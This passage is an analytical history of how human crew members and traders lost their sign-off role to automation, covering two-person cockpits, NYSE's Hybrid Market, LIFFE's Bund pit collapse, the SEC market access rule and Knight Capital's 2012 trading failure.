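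ALPA also warned that a pilot might collapse in flight. The task force found 59 cases of incapacitation between 1971 and 1980, of which 49 were on aircraft with three-person crews. Three-person crews had 2.4 times as many cases per departure as two-person crews, while the extra person alone would account for a ratio of 1.5. Longer flights probably explain much of the rest, since the ratio per flight hour was 1.3. No known case on a US scheduled airline had led to a fatal accident. The manufacturers added that a sick flight engineer could be harder to deal with than a sick copilot, because one of the pilots had to leave his seat to set the engineer's controls. The task force concluded that training mattered more than crew size, but found that not all airlines provided it.

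The union had better data on distractions. The task force agreed that three-person crews reported fewer problems with them, but it preferred to remove the distractions, for example by keeping cabin problems and meals away from pilots who were climbing or descending. The airlines said that a third person with too little to do could become a distraction himself. A study of 17 approach and landing accidents also gave some support to doubts about the third crew member as a monitor. Investigators found that he had warned the pilot of a deviation in only 2 of the 12 accidents that involved three-person crews.

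Pilots also objected that the automation might be out of order when they needed it. The manufacturers justified the smaller crew partly by equipment that did the engineer's work, but airlines may dispatch an aircraft with certain items broken if a "minimum equipment list" allows it. Pilots told the task force that they sometimes flew several legs with too many items broken. A crew of two could then have to do the engineer's work without the equipment that had replaced him. McLucas and colleagues were satisfied with how the FAA had handled this problem for the DC-9-80, but they recommended that future crew certification include tests of combined failures.

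ALPA and the engineers' union also proposed testing each new aircraft in a simulator with crews of two and three. The task force replied that training, experience, personality and cockpit design all affect performance, and that nobody could reliably isolate the effect of crew size. This may well have been true in 1981, but it also means that nobody had direct evidence that the third person made no difference.

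### Jets designed for three and flown by two

When the task force reported, Boeing was planning to certify the 767 twice, with a three-person crew in July 1982 and a two-person crew in February 1983. Eastern, the 757's first customer, had agreed under union pressure to keep a third crew position on that aircraft. George Jehn, formerly of Eastern, told Key.Aero that a standing policy required three crew members and a flight engineer's panel on any new jet, however many engines it had.

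The task force's July 1981 findings were advisory and didn't cancel any contract, but they made it hard for the unions to argue that safety required a third crew member. Boeing gave the 767 a two-person cockpit, and United began flying it in September 1982. Eastern's 757s also entered service with two pilots.

Boeing had already started building 767s for three-person crews, and accounts disagree about how many it had to convert. According to one unconfirmed recollection on a pilots' forum, the change came after work had begun on the first two aircraft meant to fly. In the same account, the change also moved some hydraulic controls to the area between the windscreen and the overhead panel, and Boeing had to redesign the structure there after tests showed that a bird strike could damage them.

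Ansett, an Australian airline, still took delivery of its 767s with a flight engineer's station because its unions insisted. It was the only airline to fly the 767 that way. The aircraft and technology were otherwise the same as at other airlines, so the difference came from Ansett's agreement with its staff.

In 1980, two-person aircraft made up 24% of the fleet but 42% of departures, so on average each made more than twice as many departures as a three-person aircraft. If average flight lengths were the same as in the 1970s, two-person aircraft accounted for only about 27% of flight hours. A third crew member therefore still flew on 76% of aircraft and 58% of departures, and for about 73% of flight hours under the same assumption. Dating the flight engineer's disappearance by a threshold such as half would give answers years apart, depending on whether the measure was aircraft, departures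 or hours.

The remaining flight engineer jobs disappeared as airlines replaced their fleets. In *Analysis of Aircraft Fleets of U.S. Major Airlines Since Deregulation*, Ferrer (1992) found that airlines responded very favourably to changes that could lower operating costs, such as the two-person cockpit. Even the 747 had a version without a flight engineer, the 747-400, which entered service in 1989. Older jets kept their engineers until they were retired. Delta retired its last 727s in 2003 and Northwest its last passenger DC-10s in 2007. Biman Bangladesh Airlines flew passengers in DC-10s until 2014, and Iran Aseman Airlines used the 727 on scheduled flights until January 2019, more than half a century after the FAA's rule change.

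### One pilot in the cruise

A later proposal would leave one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise on long routes while the other rested, so that airlines could carry fewer relief pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied the idea and concluded in 2025 that it could not be shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. Its concerns included that the lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill, that the pilots could not cross-check each other, and that the resting pilot might have to take over just after waking up.

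The Air Line Pilots Association now makes a similar case for keeping two pilots. It argues that two people side by side can coordinate by a nod or a gesture, and that the one who isn't flying watches for errors and can quickly take control if the other falls ill. Much of this resembles what the union said in 1981 about the third crew member, and a sceptic could point out that airlines removed that person without any visible rise in accidents. But the task force's answer on incapacitation depended on the remaining pilot being able to reach every control and take over at once, which a pilot asleep elsewhere in the aircraft can't do.

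The two reviews also put the burden of proof on opposite sides. In 1981 the accident record showed no difference in safety between crews of two and crews of three, and McLucas and colleagues treated that as a reason not to require the third person. EASA required evidence that the smaller crew was as safe, and kept the second pilot because it lacked that evidence. The reviews differed partly because two-person jets had already made 19 million departures, while airlines had no comparable record of leaving one pilot alone in the cruise. However, the FAA had no such record for two-person jets either when it opened the way for them in 1965.

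## Automatic quoting and execution at the New York Stock Exchange

Airlines took decades to phase out flight engineers because they had to replace their aircraft first. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) ran its own trading system, so it could change much faster. It introduced automatic execution for some small orders in 2000 and automatic price quotes in 2003. Between October 2006 and January 2007 it made automatic execution the normal method for almost every stock it traded.

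Before that, floor brokers brought in customers' orders, and the specialist in each stock organised the trading on the floor. As Mahoney and Rauterberg explain in *The Regulation of Trading Markets*, the specialist had to quote at all times both a bid price, at which he would buy, and a higher ask price, at which he would sell. The difference is the spread, which pays a dealer for being available when nobody else wants to trade.

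### One order on the floor

Suppose that in 2002 an investor wanted to buy 2,000 shares at the best available price, and the specialist was quoting a bid of $25.00 and an ask of $25.10.

The investor's broker could send the order electronically through SuperDOT or telephone a floor broker, who would walk it to the specialist's post. SuperDOT, which had begun in 1976 with market orders of 100 shares, delivered the order to the specialist's screen without anyone on the floor having to act, but it didn't complete the trade.

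Clerks also updated the quotes on investors' screens by hand. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, describe them typing from open to close and barely keeping up with matching orders, reporting trades and updating quotes. Software updated a quote only if a new or cancelled order changed the best price and the specialist had not done so within 30 seconds.

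The specialist then exposed the order to the brokers at his post. One of them might have shares to sell at $25.06, which would save the investor $80 compared with the posted ask. If nobody did, the specialist could match the order with one already waiting or sell the shares himself. Hendershott and Moulton (2007) point out in *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* that he had to execute the trade by hand in each case.

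| Step | Who acted in 2002 | When the exchange automated it |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Floor broker, or nobody if the order came electronically | From 1976, starting with the smallest orders |
| Quote | Specialist's clerk, with software as a backstop | January to May 2003 |
| Exposure to brokers | Specialist and the brokers at his post | Skipped by default from October 2006 to January 2007 |
| Execution | Specialist, except for some small orders | On request from 2000, by default from October 2006 to January 2007 |

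Manual execution was full sign-off, because no trade could happen without the specialist. The pause before execution could help customers. In 2003, Beunza and Millo watched a broker mention a large buy order to a specialist before handing it over (*Blended Automation*, 2015). The specialist hinted that many other buyers were already waiting, so the broker could come back at a better moment.

But the same pause of a few seconds let people on the floor look at an outsider's order before deciding whether to trade against it, and this was largely what the floor's critics objected to. In October 2003 the exchange fined five of its seven specialist firms a total of $150 million for abusing their position.

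### Small orders and automatic quotes

NYSE Direct+, which started in 2000, was the first way to bypass the specialist. It executed orders automatically against the posted quote, but it took only limit orders, in which the customer names the worst acceptable price, and only up to 1,099 shares. Customers had to request it specifically and wait 30 seconds before sending another order for the same account. Orders that didn't meet these conditions went to the specialist.

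Five years later Direct+ handled only 11.4% of the exchange's volume, according to the order approving its expansion, the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (2006). Direct+ excluded so many orders that this low share doesn't show that customers preferred a person. Specialists also regularly froze the automatic system for small orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets, sued some of them over this and other practices. The specialists told Beunza and Millo that they could not complete an auction while the price kept moving.

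The 2003 change to quoting was a by-product of a plan to quote separate prices for large orders. After US exchanges switched from fractions of a dollar to cents in 2001, fewer shares were on offer at the best price. The NYSE proposed a "liquidity quote", a second pair of prices good for large orders, typically of 15,000 shares or more. Specialists would need time to manage it, so the exchange also proposed that software publish the ordinary quote whenever the list of waiting orders changed.

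A dispute with data vendors then delayed the liquidity quote, but the exchange went ahead with automatic quoting. It began with six large stocks on 29 January 2003, added more than 200 over the next two months and converted the rest on 27 May. Traders hardly used the liquidity quote when it arrived in June, and the exchange dropped it in 2005 but kept automatic quoting. The decision to automate quoting can be traced to a date and an author, but someone reading the proposal in 2002 might reasonably have thought that the liquidity quote was the important part.

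The staggered start gave Hendershott and colleagues a natural experiment. They followed 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003 and compared those that had already switched with those that had not. In its simplest form, their model is:

$$L_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta Q_{it} + \delta X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *L* is the spread for stock *i* on day *t*, and *Q* is 1 if the stock had automatic quotes that day and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *β* is the effect of switching to automatic quotes. The term *α* accounts for permanent differences between stocks, *γ* for whatever affected the whole market on a given day, and *X* for other influences such as volatility.

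For the largest fifth of companies, the quoted half-spread, which is the cost of buying or selling once, fell by 0.50 basis points (hundredths of a percent), compared with an average of about 5.3 over 2001–2005. The effective half-spread, which uses actual trade prices, fell by 0.17. Fewer shares were available at the best price, but the drop was too small to cancel the gain. The study found no reliable benefit for the smallest companies. Most of them made the switch on the last day, which left little to compare.

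Hendershott and colleagues attribute the improvement to trading by computer programs, which could react faster once quotes updated automatically. Electronic messages rose by about 50% in the most active stocks. Their argument assumes that automatic quotes affected spreads only through those programs. But quotes may also be more accurate when nobody has to type them in, and that could narrow the measured spread even if nobody traded differently. The estimate for the switch as a whole doesn't rely on this assumption, but it does depend on the order of the rollout, and the exchange had chosen early stocks partly because their specialists were receptive to new technology.

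Specialists still executed most trades by hand after May 2003, and the exchange's market share stayed at about 80%.

### Regulation NMS and the Hybrid Market

Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005, ended the protection of manual quotes against "trade-throughs", which are trades at a worse price on another market. Suppose the NYSE was offering shares at $25.10 and an electronic market at $25.11. Under the old US rules, the electronic market was not supposed to fill a buy order at $25.11, even though a specialist at the NYSE might take many seconds to respond. The new rule protected the $25.10 offer only if the NYSE would execute against it automatically. The SEC (2010) later wrote that nearly everyone who commented on the rule considered the protection of manual quotes seriously outdated.

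Beunza and Millo call this a mandate to automate. They say the exchange had to respond to orders within a second from 2007, while a floor auction could take up to 30 seconds. "Mandate" describes the effect well but overstates the law, which let an exchange go on trading by hand but no longer required competitors to respect its prices if it did.

The NYSE responded with the Hybrid Market, which the SEC (2006) approved on 22 March 2006. After two preparatory phases, the exchange began switching stocks to wider automatic execution on 6 October and finished on 24 January 2007. The Hybrid Market raised the size limit from 1,099 shares to one million, abolished the 30-second wait and admitted market orders. It also reversed the default, so that an order that could trade immediately did so automatically unless the customer asked for the auction.

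Specialists kept their posts and their duty to quote. They could also run their own trading algorithms, which the exchange required outside auditors to review every year. Under Hybrid, manual execution became compulsory again only in certain conditions. If a price moved too far too quickly, it reached a "liquidity replenishment point", at which automatic execution stopped and the specialist held an auction. Just after the switch, automatic execution was available 98.9% of the time.

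How much human control had already gone by then depends on the measure. Hendershott and Moulton show that the share of the exchange's volume traded by specialists and floor brokers fell from more than half at the start of 1999 to slightly more than 20% in June 2006. But those figures measure who was buying and selling, not who executed the trades. Even when two electronic orders matched with no floor trader buying or selling, the specialist usually still had to execute the trade. Direct+ handled only 11.4% of volume in 2005, so people still executed almost nine-tenths. The floor's share of buying and selling declined gradually as customers chose other routes, but most of the human sign-off ended with one change to the software's default, rolled out over less than four months.

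### What changed for investors

According to the SEC, in January 2005, before the change, the NYSE handled 79.1% of the volume in its listed stocks and took an average of 10.1 seconds to execute small orders. By October 2009 its share had fallen to 25.1% and the time to 0.7 seconds. The fall in share overstates the loss to the NYSE's parent company, which had also bought an all-electronic exchange, now NYSE Arca, whose trades are counted separately. In September 2009 Arca handled almost as much of the overall US market as the NYSE did.

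Over the same period, daily trades in NYSE-listed stocks across all markets rose from 2.9 million to 22.1 million. In a trading day of six and a half hours, that is an increase from about 124 trades a second to about 940. Returning to manual execution in 2009 would have required either far fewer trades or far more people than the exchange had lost.

The SEC said explicitly that its figures did not show whether investors were better off. Hendershott and Moulton tested part of that question by matching 500 NYSE stocks with 500 Nasdaq stocks of similar size and price. Nasdaq was already electronic and didn't adopt Hybrid, so its stocks show what was happening in the wider market:

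$$\text{effect} = (\text{NYSE}_{\text{after}} - \text{NYSE}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{Nasdaq}_{\text{after}} - \text{Nasdaq}_{\text{before}})$$

Effective spreads rose by 0.53 basis points, or almost 10%, in all but the smallest fifth of companies. For the largest companies, the increase was 0.43 basis points on an average of 2.78. Someone who bought $10,000 of such a stock and sold it again would have paid about 43 cents more, which is trivial for one investor but a large sum over billions of shares. The increase lasted through the following months.

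In *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*, Hendershott and Moulton (2011) attribute the wider spreads to adverse selection, the risk that the other side of a trade knows something the dealer doesn't. They also find that prices became less noisy and therefore more efficient. In their 2007 draft, wider price swings within five-minute periods had pointed to more noise. Both the draft and the published paper report wider spreads, so that result seems more reliable than the one about efficiency.

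The draft also has a plausible account of what the floor lost. Before Hybrid, trades entirely between people on the floor moved prices less than fully electronic trades did, and afterwards they moved prices more. People who deal with each other every day can punish a colleague who exploits them, and this seems to have worked less well once fewer of them took part. However, these trades made up less than 2% of volume, a small base for a claim about cooperation on the whole floor.

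Automation therefore lowered trading costs in 2003 and raised them in 2006. The two effects were roughly similar in size: doubling the 2003 half-spread to match Hendershott and Moulton's measure gives a fall of about 0.34 basis points for large companies. In 2003 software took over the typing while people still decided how to complete a trade, but Hybrid took most of those decisions away from them. The samples and methods differ, so the comparison is approximate, but it is a reason not to treat automation as a single step with a single effect.

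### Regulator, exchange or competitors

Beunza and Millo conclude from their interviews that the exchange automated because the law forced it to, not because fast matching software had become available. Lawrence Harris, a former chief economist of the SEC, went further, writing that SEC decisions have "effectively determined market structure" for US shares (quoted by Mahoney and Rauterberg). He is hardly neutral, since Beunza and Millo credit him with persuading the SEC not to exempt the NYSE from the new system.

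In 1975 Congress told the SEC to promote a national market system. One of the system's five goals was to let investors' orders meet without a dealer, provided this was consistent with efficiency and good execution. Congress left the SEC to decide how and when to pursue that goal, and the SEC did not withdraw protection from manual quotes until thirty years later.

The NYSE submitted its first Hybrid proposal on 9 February 2004, the year before the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, so it wasn't yet obeying the rule, though it may well have been anticipating it. When a pilot began in December 2005, chief executive John Thain presented it as greater choice for customers, as Langton (2005) reported in *NYSE begins Hybrid Market roll-out*. The exchange also gave growing volume and the new rule as reasons. It had some freedom over the design, since Thain kept the trading floor even though London and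 Paris had closed theirs.

Floor traders no longer had the power to refuse automation. Thain had the exchange buy out its members' seats, which gave him control of the board, and he added other businesses until the floor brought in only about a tenth of revenue. In March 2006 people on the floor protested by booing at the closing bell.

Competition from electronic markets does not fully explain why the NYSE automated. Island, an early electronic venue that matched orders by algorithm, opened in 1996, and several similar venues soon followed. Yet the NYSE still had 79.1% of the trading in the stocks it listed at the start of 2005. The protection of manual quotes was probably one reason that rivals with better technology had not taken most of its business. Once that protection was due to end, staying slow became much riskier for the exchange.

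The SEC's rule therefore seems to have been the most important decision, although it worked by exposing the exchange to competitors. An event tree containing only the March 2006 approval would leave this out. The SEC could still have rejected Hybrid that month, but that would have left the NYSE with manual quotes that its rivals would soon be free to ignore. Hybrid was an opening decision for the NYSE, where most trades were still manual, but it brought the exchange closer to what the rest of the market was already doing.

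### The people who stayed

Hybrid worked badly for the specialists. They were supposed to hold auctions while software matched orders in the same stock, but the orders often traded elsewhere before an auction could finish. Beunza and Millo, who visited the exchange 29 times between 2008 and 2010, found three of its five trading rooms closed. One specialist firm had handed back its licence because it thought the licence was worthless.

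In November 2008 the exchange separated automated from manual trading. Specialists became "designated market makers", who traded by algorithm during the day and gave up their advance look at incoming orders. They held manual auctions only at the opening, at the close, in special situations and when prices moved violently. In 2009 Beunza and Millo watched one market maker for an hour as he stood in front of six screens, and no broker came to talk to him. The opening and closing auctions provided as much as 70% of the market-making firms' income and kept the skill of running an auction in daily use.

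Beunza and Millo argue that this skill proved valuable in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Some shares traded for a penny on electronic markets. Other exchanges cancelled about 15,000 trades as clearly erroneous, while the NYSE floor cancelled none. Procter & Gamble fell to $39 elsewhere but only to $56 at the NYSE. One trader said market makers had to remember that prices on other exchanges were "not real".

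This is good evidence that the NYSE's arrangement worked better that afternoon, but weaker evidence that human judgement was the reason. The replenishment points stopped automatic trading before anyone made a judgement, and a pause alone might have prevented many of the absurd prices. Other markets could ignore the NYSE's quotes while it was paused, so some bad trades may have happened elsewhere instead. The exchange's lawyer replied that its market share rose during the crash, from 21% to 26%. That makes it unlikely that floor traders merely stood aside, but the figure comes from an interested party and covers a full half-hour. NYSE Arca, which had the same owner but no floor, did have to cancel trades. However, it lacked both the pause and the people, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

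The NYSE closed its floor on 23 March 2020 because of the pandemic and began to reopen it in late May. Trading continued electronically in between. By then, no trade needed anyone on the floor to take effect. It is harder to tell whether people there still improved prices, because the floor closed during one of the most turbulent months in stock market history. A simple comparison of spreads before and after the closure would mostly measure the turbulence. A fair test has to compare NYSE stocks with similar Nasdaq stocks over the same weeks, and look separately at the opening and closing auctions, where the floor still played its largest role.

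## Futures pits and computer-generated orders

The NYSE automated its own trading system, and customers' orders moved with it. In Bund futures, which are contracts on German government bonds, almost all trading instead moved to a different exchange. It went in 1997 and 1998 from a London exchange, where people traded by shouting, to a Frankfurt exchange that had never had a trading floor. The London exchange closed its Bund pit only after the business had gone.

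### Trading in a pit

A futures contract commits two parties to a sale at a fixed price on a later date. Under open outcry, traders stood in a ring called a pit and shouted or signalled their prices. A customer telephoned a broker, who passed the order to a floor broker in the pit. The floor broker called out a price and quantity until another trader accepted, and both wrote the deal down. No specialist ran the pit, but manual execution served as sign-off because a trade could take effect only when two people in the pit had agreed to it.

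On an electronic exchange, a broker types the order and a computer matches it with an opposite one. People expected this to be cheaper because one broker could both talk to the client and enter the order, while a pit also needed a floor broker (Cantillon and Yin, 2007, *How and When Do Markets Tip?*). Defenders of open outcry replied that pits worked better for volatile markets and complex strategies.

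The London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) opened with pits in 1982 and added a Bund contract in 1988. In January 1990, seventeen German banks launched Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB) in Frankfurt, which traded electronically from its first day. DTB introduced an almost identical Bund contract that November.

During the day, a Bund trade at LIFFE needed people, because the exchange's own electronic system ran only outside pit hours. But customers could avoid the floor broker by trading the Bund on another exchange, which required no change to LIFFE's rules.

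### How the Bund moved to Frankfurt

DTB started badly. In 1991 leading German banks agreed to support it by acting as market makers, and its share of Bund futures rose to almost 20% by July. From 1992 to 1996 the share stayed at about 30%.

The figures for the next two years come from Pirrong's *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market* (2005) and newspapers of the time. Verity's *Liffe still losing ground to rival* (1998) reported the market shares for March and April 1998. The Independent had reported a 39% share for LIFFE in an earlier month, probably February.

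| Month | LIFFE's share of Bund futures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | About 65% | Pirrong |
| December 1997 | About 60% | Pirrong |
| January 1998 | About 43% | Pirrong |
| February 1998 | 39% | The Independent |
| March 1998 | About 30% | Verity |
| April 1998 | 19% | Verity |
| June 1998 | Under 18% | Pirrong |
| July 1998 | Under 5% | Pirrong |
| October 1998 | Under 0.1% | Pirrong |

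The January 1998 figure is December's share minus the 17 points that Pirrong says DTB gained in January. The sources disagree about 1997. Cantillon and Yin, who average volumes over three months, show the exchanges almost level at the end of the year, while Verity gives LIFFE 70% in the summer. But they all describe LIFFE's share collapsing in the spring of 1998. When the June contract expired, LIFFE's traders held a minute's silence. That day they traded about 31,000 September contracts, according to The Independent, and DTB traded more than 270,800.

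Pirrong attributes the timing mainly to fees. In late 1997, DTB's wider spreads cost a trader about $0.50 more per contract than LIFFE's. On 1 January 1998, DTB capped each user's total fees, so a large trader who had reached the cap paid no fee on further contracts, while LIFFE still charged about $0.66. Even with its wider spreads, DTB was now about $0.16 cheaper for that trader on each contract, which covered bonds with a face value of 250,000 marks. LIFFE didn't cut its fees until 27 March, by which time it had lost about half of its December share.

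A small saving can have such a large effect because traders prefer to be where other traders are. Each trader who leaves makes the old market a little harder to trade in and the new one easier. Pirrong also calculates that the same fee cut would not have been enough in June 1997, when large orders still moved prices much more at DTB than at LIFFE. DTB therefore had to grow during 1997 before the cut could work.

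Cantillon and Yin trace much of that growth to rules about access. At first a firm needed an office in Germany to trade on DTB. A European directive that came into force in January 1996 let investment firms in any member state connect from their home country. DTB had lobbied the British authorities without success, but the directive made their consent unnecessary. In February 1996 the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), issued a letter allowing traders in the United States to use DTB, although Pirrong dates the CFTC's permission for US terminals to March 1997.

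Most of the firms that joined DTB had not been members of LIFFE. Between late 1990 and early 1999, LIFFE's membership never fell below 141 by Cantillon and Yin's count, while DTB's reached 309. LIFFE's membership numbers alone would therefore have given almost no sign that its main market was disappearing. Some of the new DTB members had probably traded at LIFFE through brokers before joining DTB. Cantillon and Yin called their results preliminary, and they studied who joined each exchange, not how much each firm traded.

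Their account is compatible with Pirrong's, since wider access could have built up DTB's business until a fee cut was enough to tip the market. Both explanations include decisions with known dates, none of which concerned human traders. The directive dealt with cross-border investment services, the CFTC's letter with foreign exchanges, and the January announcement with prices. An analyst looking in 1996 for threats to the human role in Bund trading would have had little reason to read any of them.

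The pit also had an advantage. Pirrong estimates that on days when 100,000 to 200,000 contracts changed hands, a trade of a given size moved the price about 3.5 times as much on DTB's screens as in LIFFE's pit. Anonymity may explain this, because a trader with private information can hide more easily behind a screen than in a pit. The estimate is rough, since LIFFE's records had no reliable trade sizes and Pirrong had to infer them statistically. The pit didn't have to be worse at everything to disappear, since it cost more to run and customers could leave it one at a time.

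### Who closed the pits

LIFFE's members owned the exchange and had a say in how it changed, a structure that Euromoney blamed for holding it back. In March 1998, after losing most of its Bund trading, LIFFE announced an electronic system that would run alongside the pits. Members were due to vote on the plan on 21 May. By the end of August, any Bund trading left at LIFFE was entirely electronic.

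Customers had already moved before that closure, but the next one is harder to classify. LIFFE still dominated short-term interest rate futures, and in 1998 a spokesperson told Verity that no existing electronic platform could reproduce how the pits traded them. The following year LIFFE offered these contracts both in the pit and on its new system, LIFFE CONNECT. The Independent's *Liffe clients stick with pits* reported that LIFFE CONNECT handled only about a quarter of trading in short sterling, the contract on British interest rates.

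On 25 October 1999 LIFFE nevertheless announced that floor trading in these futures would end after 19 November, citing customer demand (LIFFE, 1999). The Independent's *Outcry among Liffe traders as Stir pits close* reported complaints from floor traders that the exchange had rushed the decision to save money and had cut short a promised transition. The screen's share may have risen before the announcement, but if it was still near a quarter, LIFFE was closing a pit that customers still chose for most of their trades. The exchange could do that because these customers, unlike Bund traders, had no large rival exchange to go to.

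LIFFE's financial options left the floor after 28 April 2000. The last pits, for commodities such as cocoa and coffee, closed on 24 November 2000 (Evans, *There's Liffe, but not as they knew it*).

Chicago took much longer. By 2005 open outcry handled about 30% of trading there, according to The TRADE's *Farewell open outcry*. CME Group, which owns the Chicago Board of Trade and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, closed most of its futures pits in July 2015, when their share of trading had fallen to 1%. City A.M.'s *Chicago Mercantile Exchange ends open-outcry trading after 167 years* puts electronic trading at 88% that year. The remaining 11% was probably privately negotiated deals, so not all the trading that left the pits went electronic.

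CME kept its options pits and said they would stay open as long as enough customers used them. In April 2016, it planned to close its New York options pits. On one day around that time, more than 200,000 crude oil options traded electronically and just over 3,000 traded on the floor (Fortune, 2016).

| Pit | Closed | Floor's share of trading beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| LIFFE Bund futures | August 1998 | Under 5% of the whole market in July |
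| LIFFE short sterling futures | November 1999 | About three-quarters while both systems ran |
| CME futures, Chicago and New York | July 2015 | 1% across CME's exchanges |
| CME crude oil options, New York | Planned in 2016 | About 1.5% on one day |

The New York closure needed the CFTC's approval, so the regulator could formally have refused it, but that would have kept open a room where people made about one trade in seventy. In 2021 CME decided to close most of the remaining pits permanently and keep only the one for options on Eurodollar interest rates, Daily Maverick reported. A former Chicago trader told The TRADE that the floor had been "dead in 2004" and that he was surprised the closure took so long.

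In April 2025, a dwindling number of dealers still shouted orders at the London Metal Exchange, Europe's last open-outcry trading floor, according to Fortune's *Landlines and leather benches* (2025).

### From typed orders to generated ones

An electronic exchange removes the person who executes a trade, but someone may still type every order. Software took over that work in stages. At first a trader chose what to buy and entered the order by hand. Later the trader chose the stock and the amount, but a program divided the order into smaller ones and decided when and where to send them. In high-frequency trading, a program also decides whether to trade.

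By the end of 2010, high-frequency firms accounted for more than half of US share trading, and a single firm could make over a million trades in a day. Schapiro (2010), then SEC chair, gave the Senate these figures in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure*. A million trades over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day is about 43 a second, too many for anyone to approve one by one.

US markets don't seem to have had a general rule that a person must enter each order, so regulators had none to repeal. The best-known exception comes from a story about Thomas Peterffy, who later founded the brokerage Interactive Brokers. In 1987 he connected a Nasdaq terminal in his office to a computer that chose trades and sent the orders itself. A visiting Nasdaq official objected that orders had to be typed on the keyboard. Peterffy's engineers then pointed a camera at the screen so the computer could read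 it, and built a machine with mechanical fingers to press the keys.

Christopher Steiner tells this story in *Automate This* (2012), relying largely on Peterffy's own recollections. It is plausible, but the exact wording of Nasdaq's requirement is crucial, and one interested witness's memory is weak evidence for that. If Peterffy remembers correctly, the requirement specified keystrokes, which a machine could supply, so it stayed in force while the human role it assumed disappeared.

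Elsewhere, trading firms made their own decisions to adopt order-generating software, and nobody had to lift a requirement first. Somebody at each firm presumably approved the software and may have left a record, so this wasn't drift in the strict sense. But those records would be spread over hundreds of firms, and none would cover the market as a whole.

### Sponsored access and the 2010 rule

Only members can send orders directly to a stock exchange, and each order carries the identifier of the member responsible for it. Under sponsored access, a member broker lets a client trade under the broker's identifier. The client's orders may pass through the broker's checks or go straight to the exchange. If they go straight to the exchange, which is known as "unfiltered" or "naked" access, the broker could be answerable for an order it first saw after the trade. Fast trading firms liked unfiltered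 access because every check adds a delay. The consultancy Aite Group estimated in 2009 that it accounted for 38% of US share volume.

The SEC proposed to end the practice in January 2010 and adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November. The rule covers brokers' own trading as well as their clients', and works roughly as follows:

1. The broker sets a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for itself, and keeps a written description of its controls.
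2. Before an order goes out, the controls must block it if it would take the total over a limit.
3. They must also block orders that look like mistakes, because the price or size is unreasonable or because the order duplicates earlier ones.
4. They must stop orders that would break rules applying before entry, such as a ban on trading a particular share. Only people and accounts that the broker has authorised may use the system.
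5. The broker's surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately after execution.
6. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a client generally can't supply its own. Under a narrow exception, a broker may assign some of the regulatory checks to a client that is also a registered broker.

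People choose the limits, authorise users, read the reports and certify the system, while software decides whether each order may proceed. The rule therefore restored a check that sponsored access had removed, but it did not require a person to approve orders.

The flash crash of May 2010 came between the proposal and the final rule. Broad US share indexes fell by more than 5% in five minutes. Schapiro told the Senate that 326 securities had lost more than 60% of their value and that exchanges had cancelled over 20,000 trades. Beunza and Millo put the number of cancelled trades at 15,000. In a joint report that September, SEC and CFTC staff partly blamed a program that one investor had used to sell 75,000 stock-index futures. The program set its pace by recent trading volume, without regard to price or time, so it finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size by the same investor,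 with people handling part of it, had taken more than five hours.

The SEC had already proposed the market access rule four months before the crash, but the crash did lead to other automatic safeguards. From June 2010, exchanges tested a system that paused trading in a large company's shares if the price moved by 10% within five minutes.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker whose trading made up about a tenth of the volume in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software installation cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how this happened. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

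Knight's order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders and divided them into "child" orders for the market. Its code included a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. While Power Peg was in use, a counter counted the shares bought or sold and stopped the child orders when the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

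Suppose a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router bought them in lots of 100. Without the counter to stop it after ten lots, the router would go on buying.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a retail trading programme that the NYSE was about to launch. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting in each order, that had previously switched on Power Peg. A technician began installing the code on 27 July but missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed the omission, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

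The first warnings were 97 e-mails that an internal system sent to staff from about 8:01 on the morning of the launch. They mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them as they arrived. The fault was still in place when the market opened at 9:30.

Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth read the flag in the old way, started Power Peg and sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it didn't pass that information to SMARS. In 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. It made about 1,500 trades a second. A person typing an order every five seconds would have entered 540 in the same 45 minutes.

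Senior staff almost immediately saw the positions building up on Knight's main risk monitor. But the monitor sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology team tried to find the fault while the system was still live. One attempt was to remove the new code from the seven servers that were working, which started Power Peg on those as well.

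By the end, Knight had made net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. The account that collected these trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the account to anything that could stop orders. If the positions had grown steadily, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. No person watching a screen could have enforced that limit, though an automatic block might have.

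The trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by over 10%.

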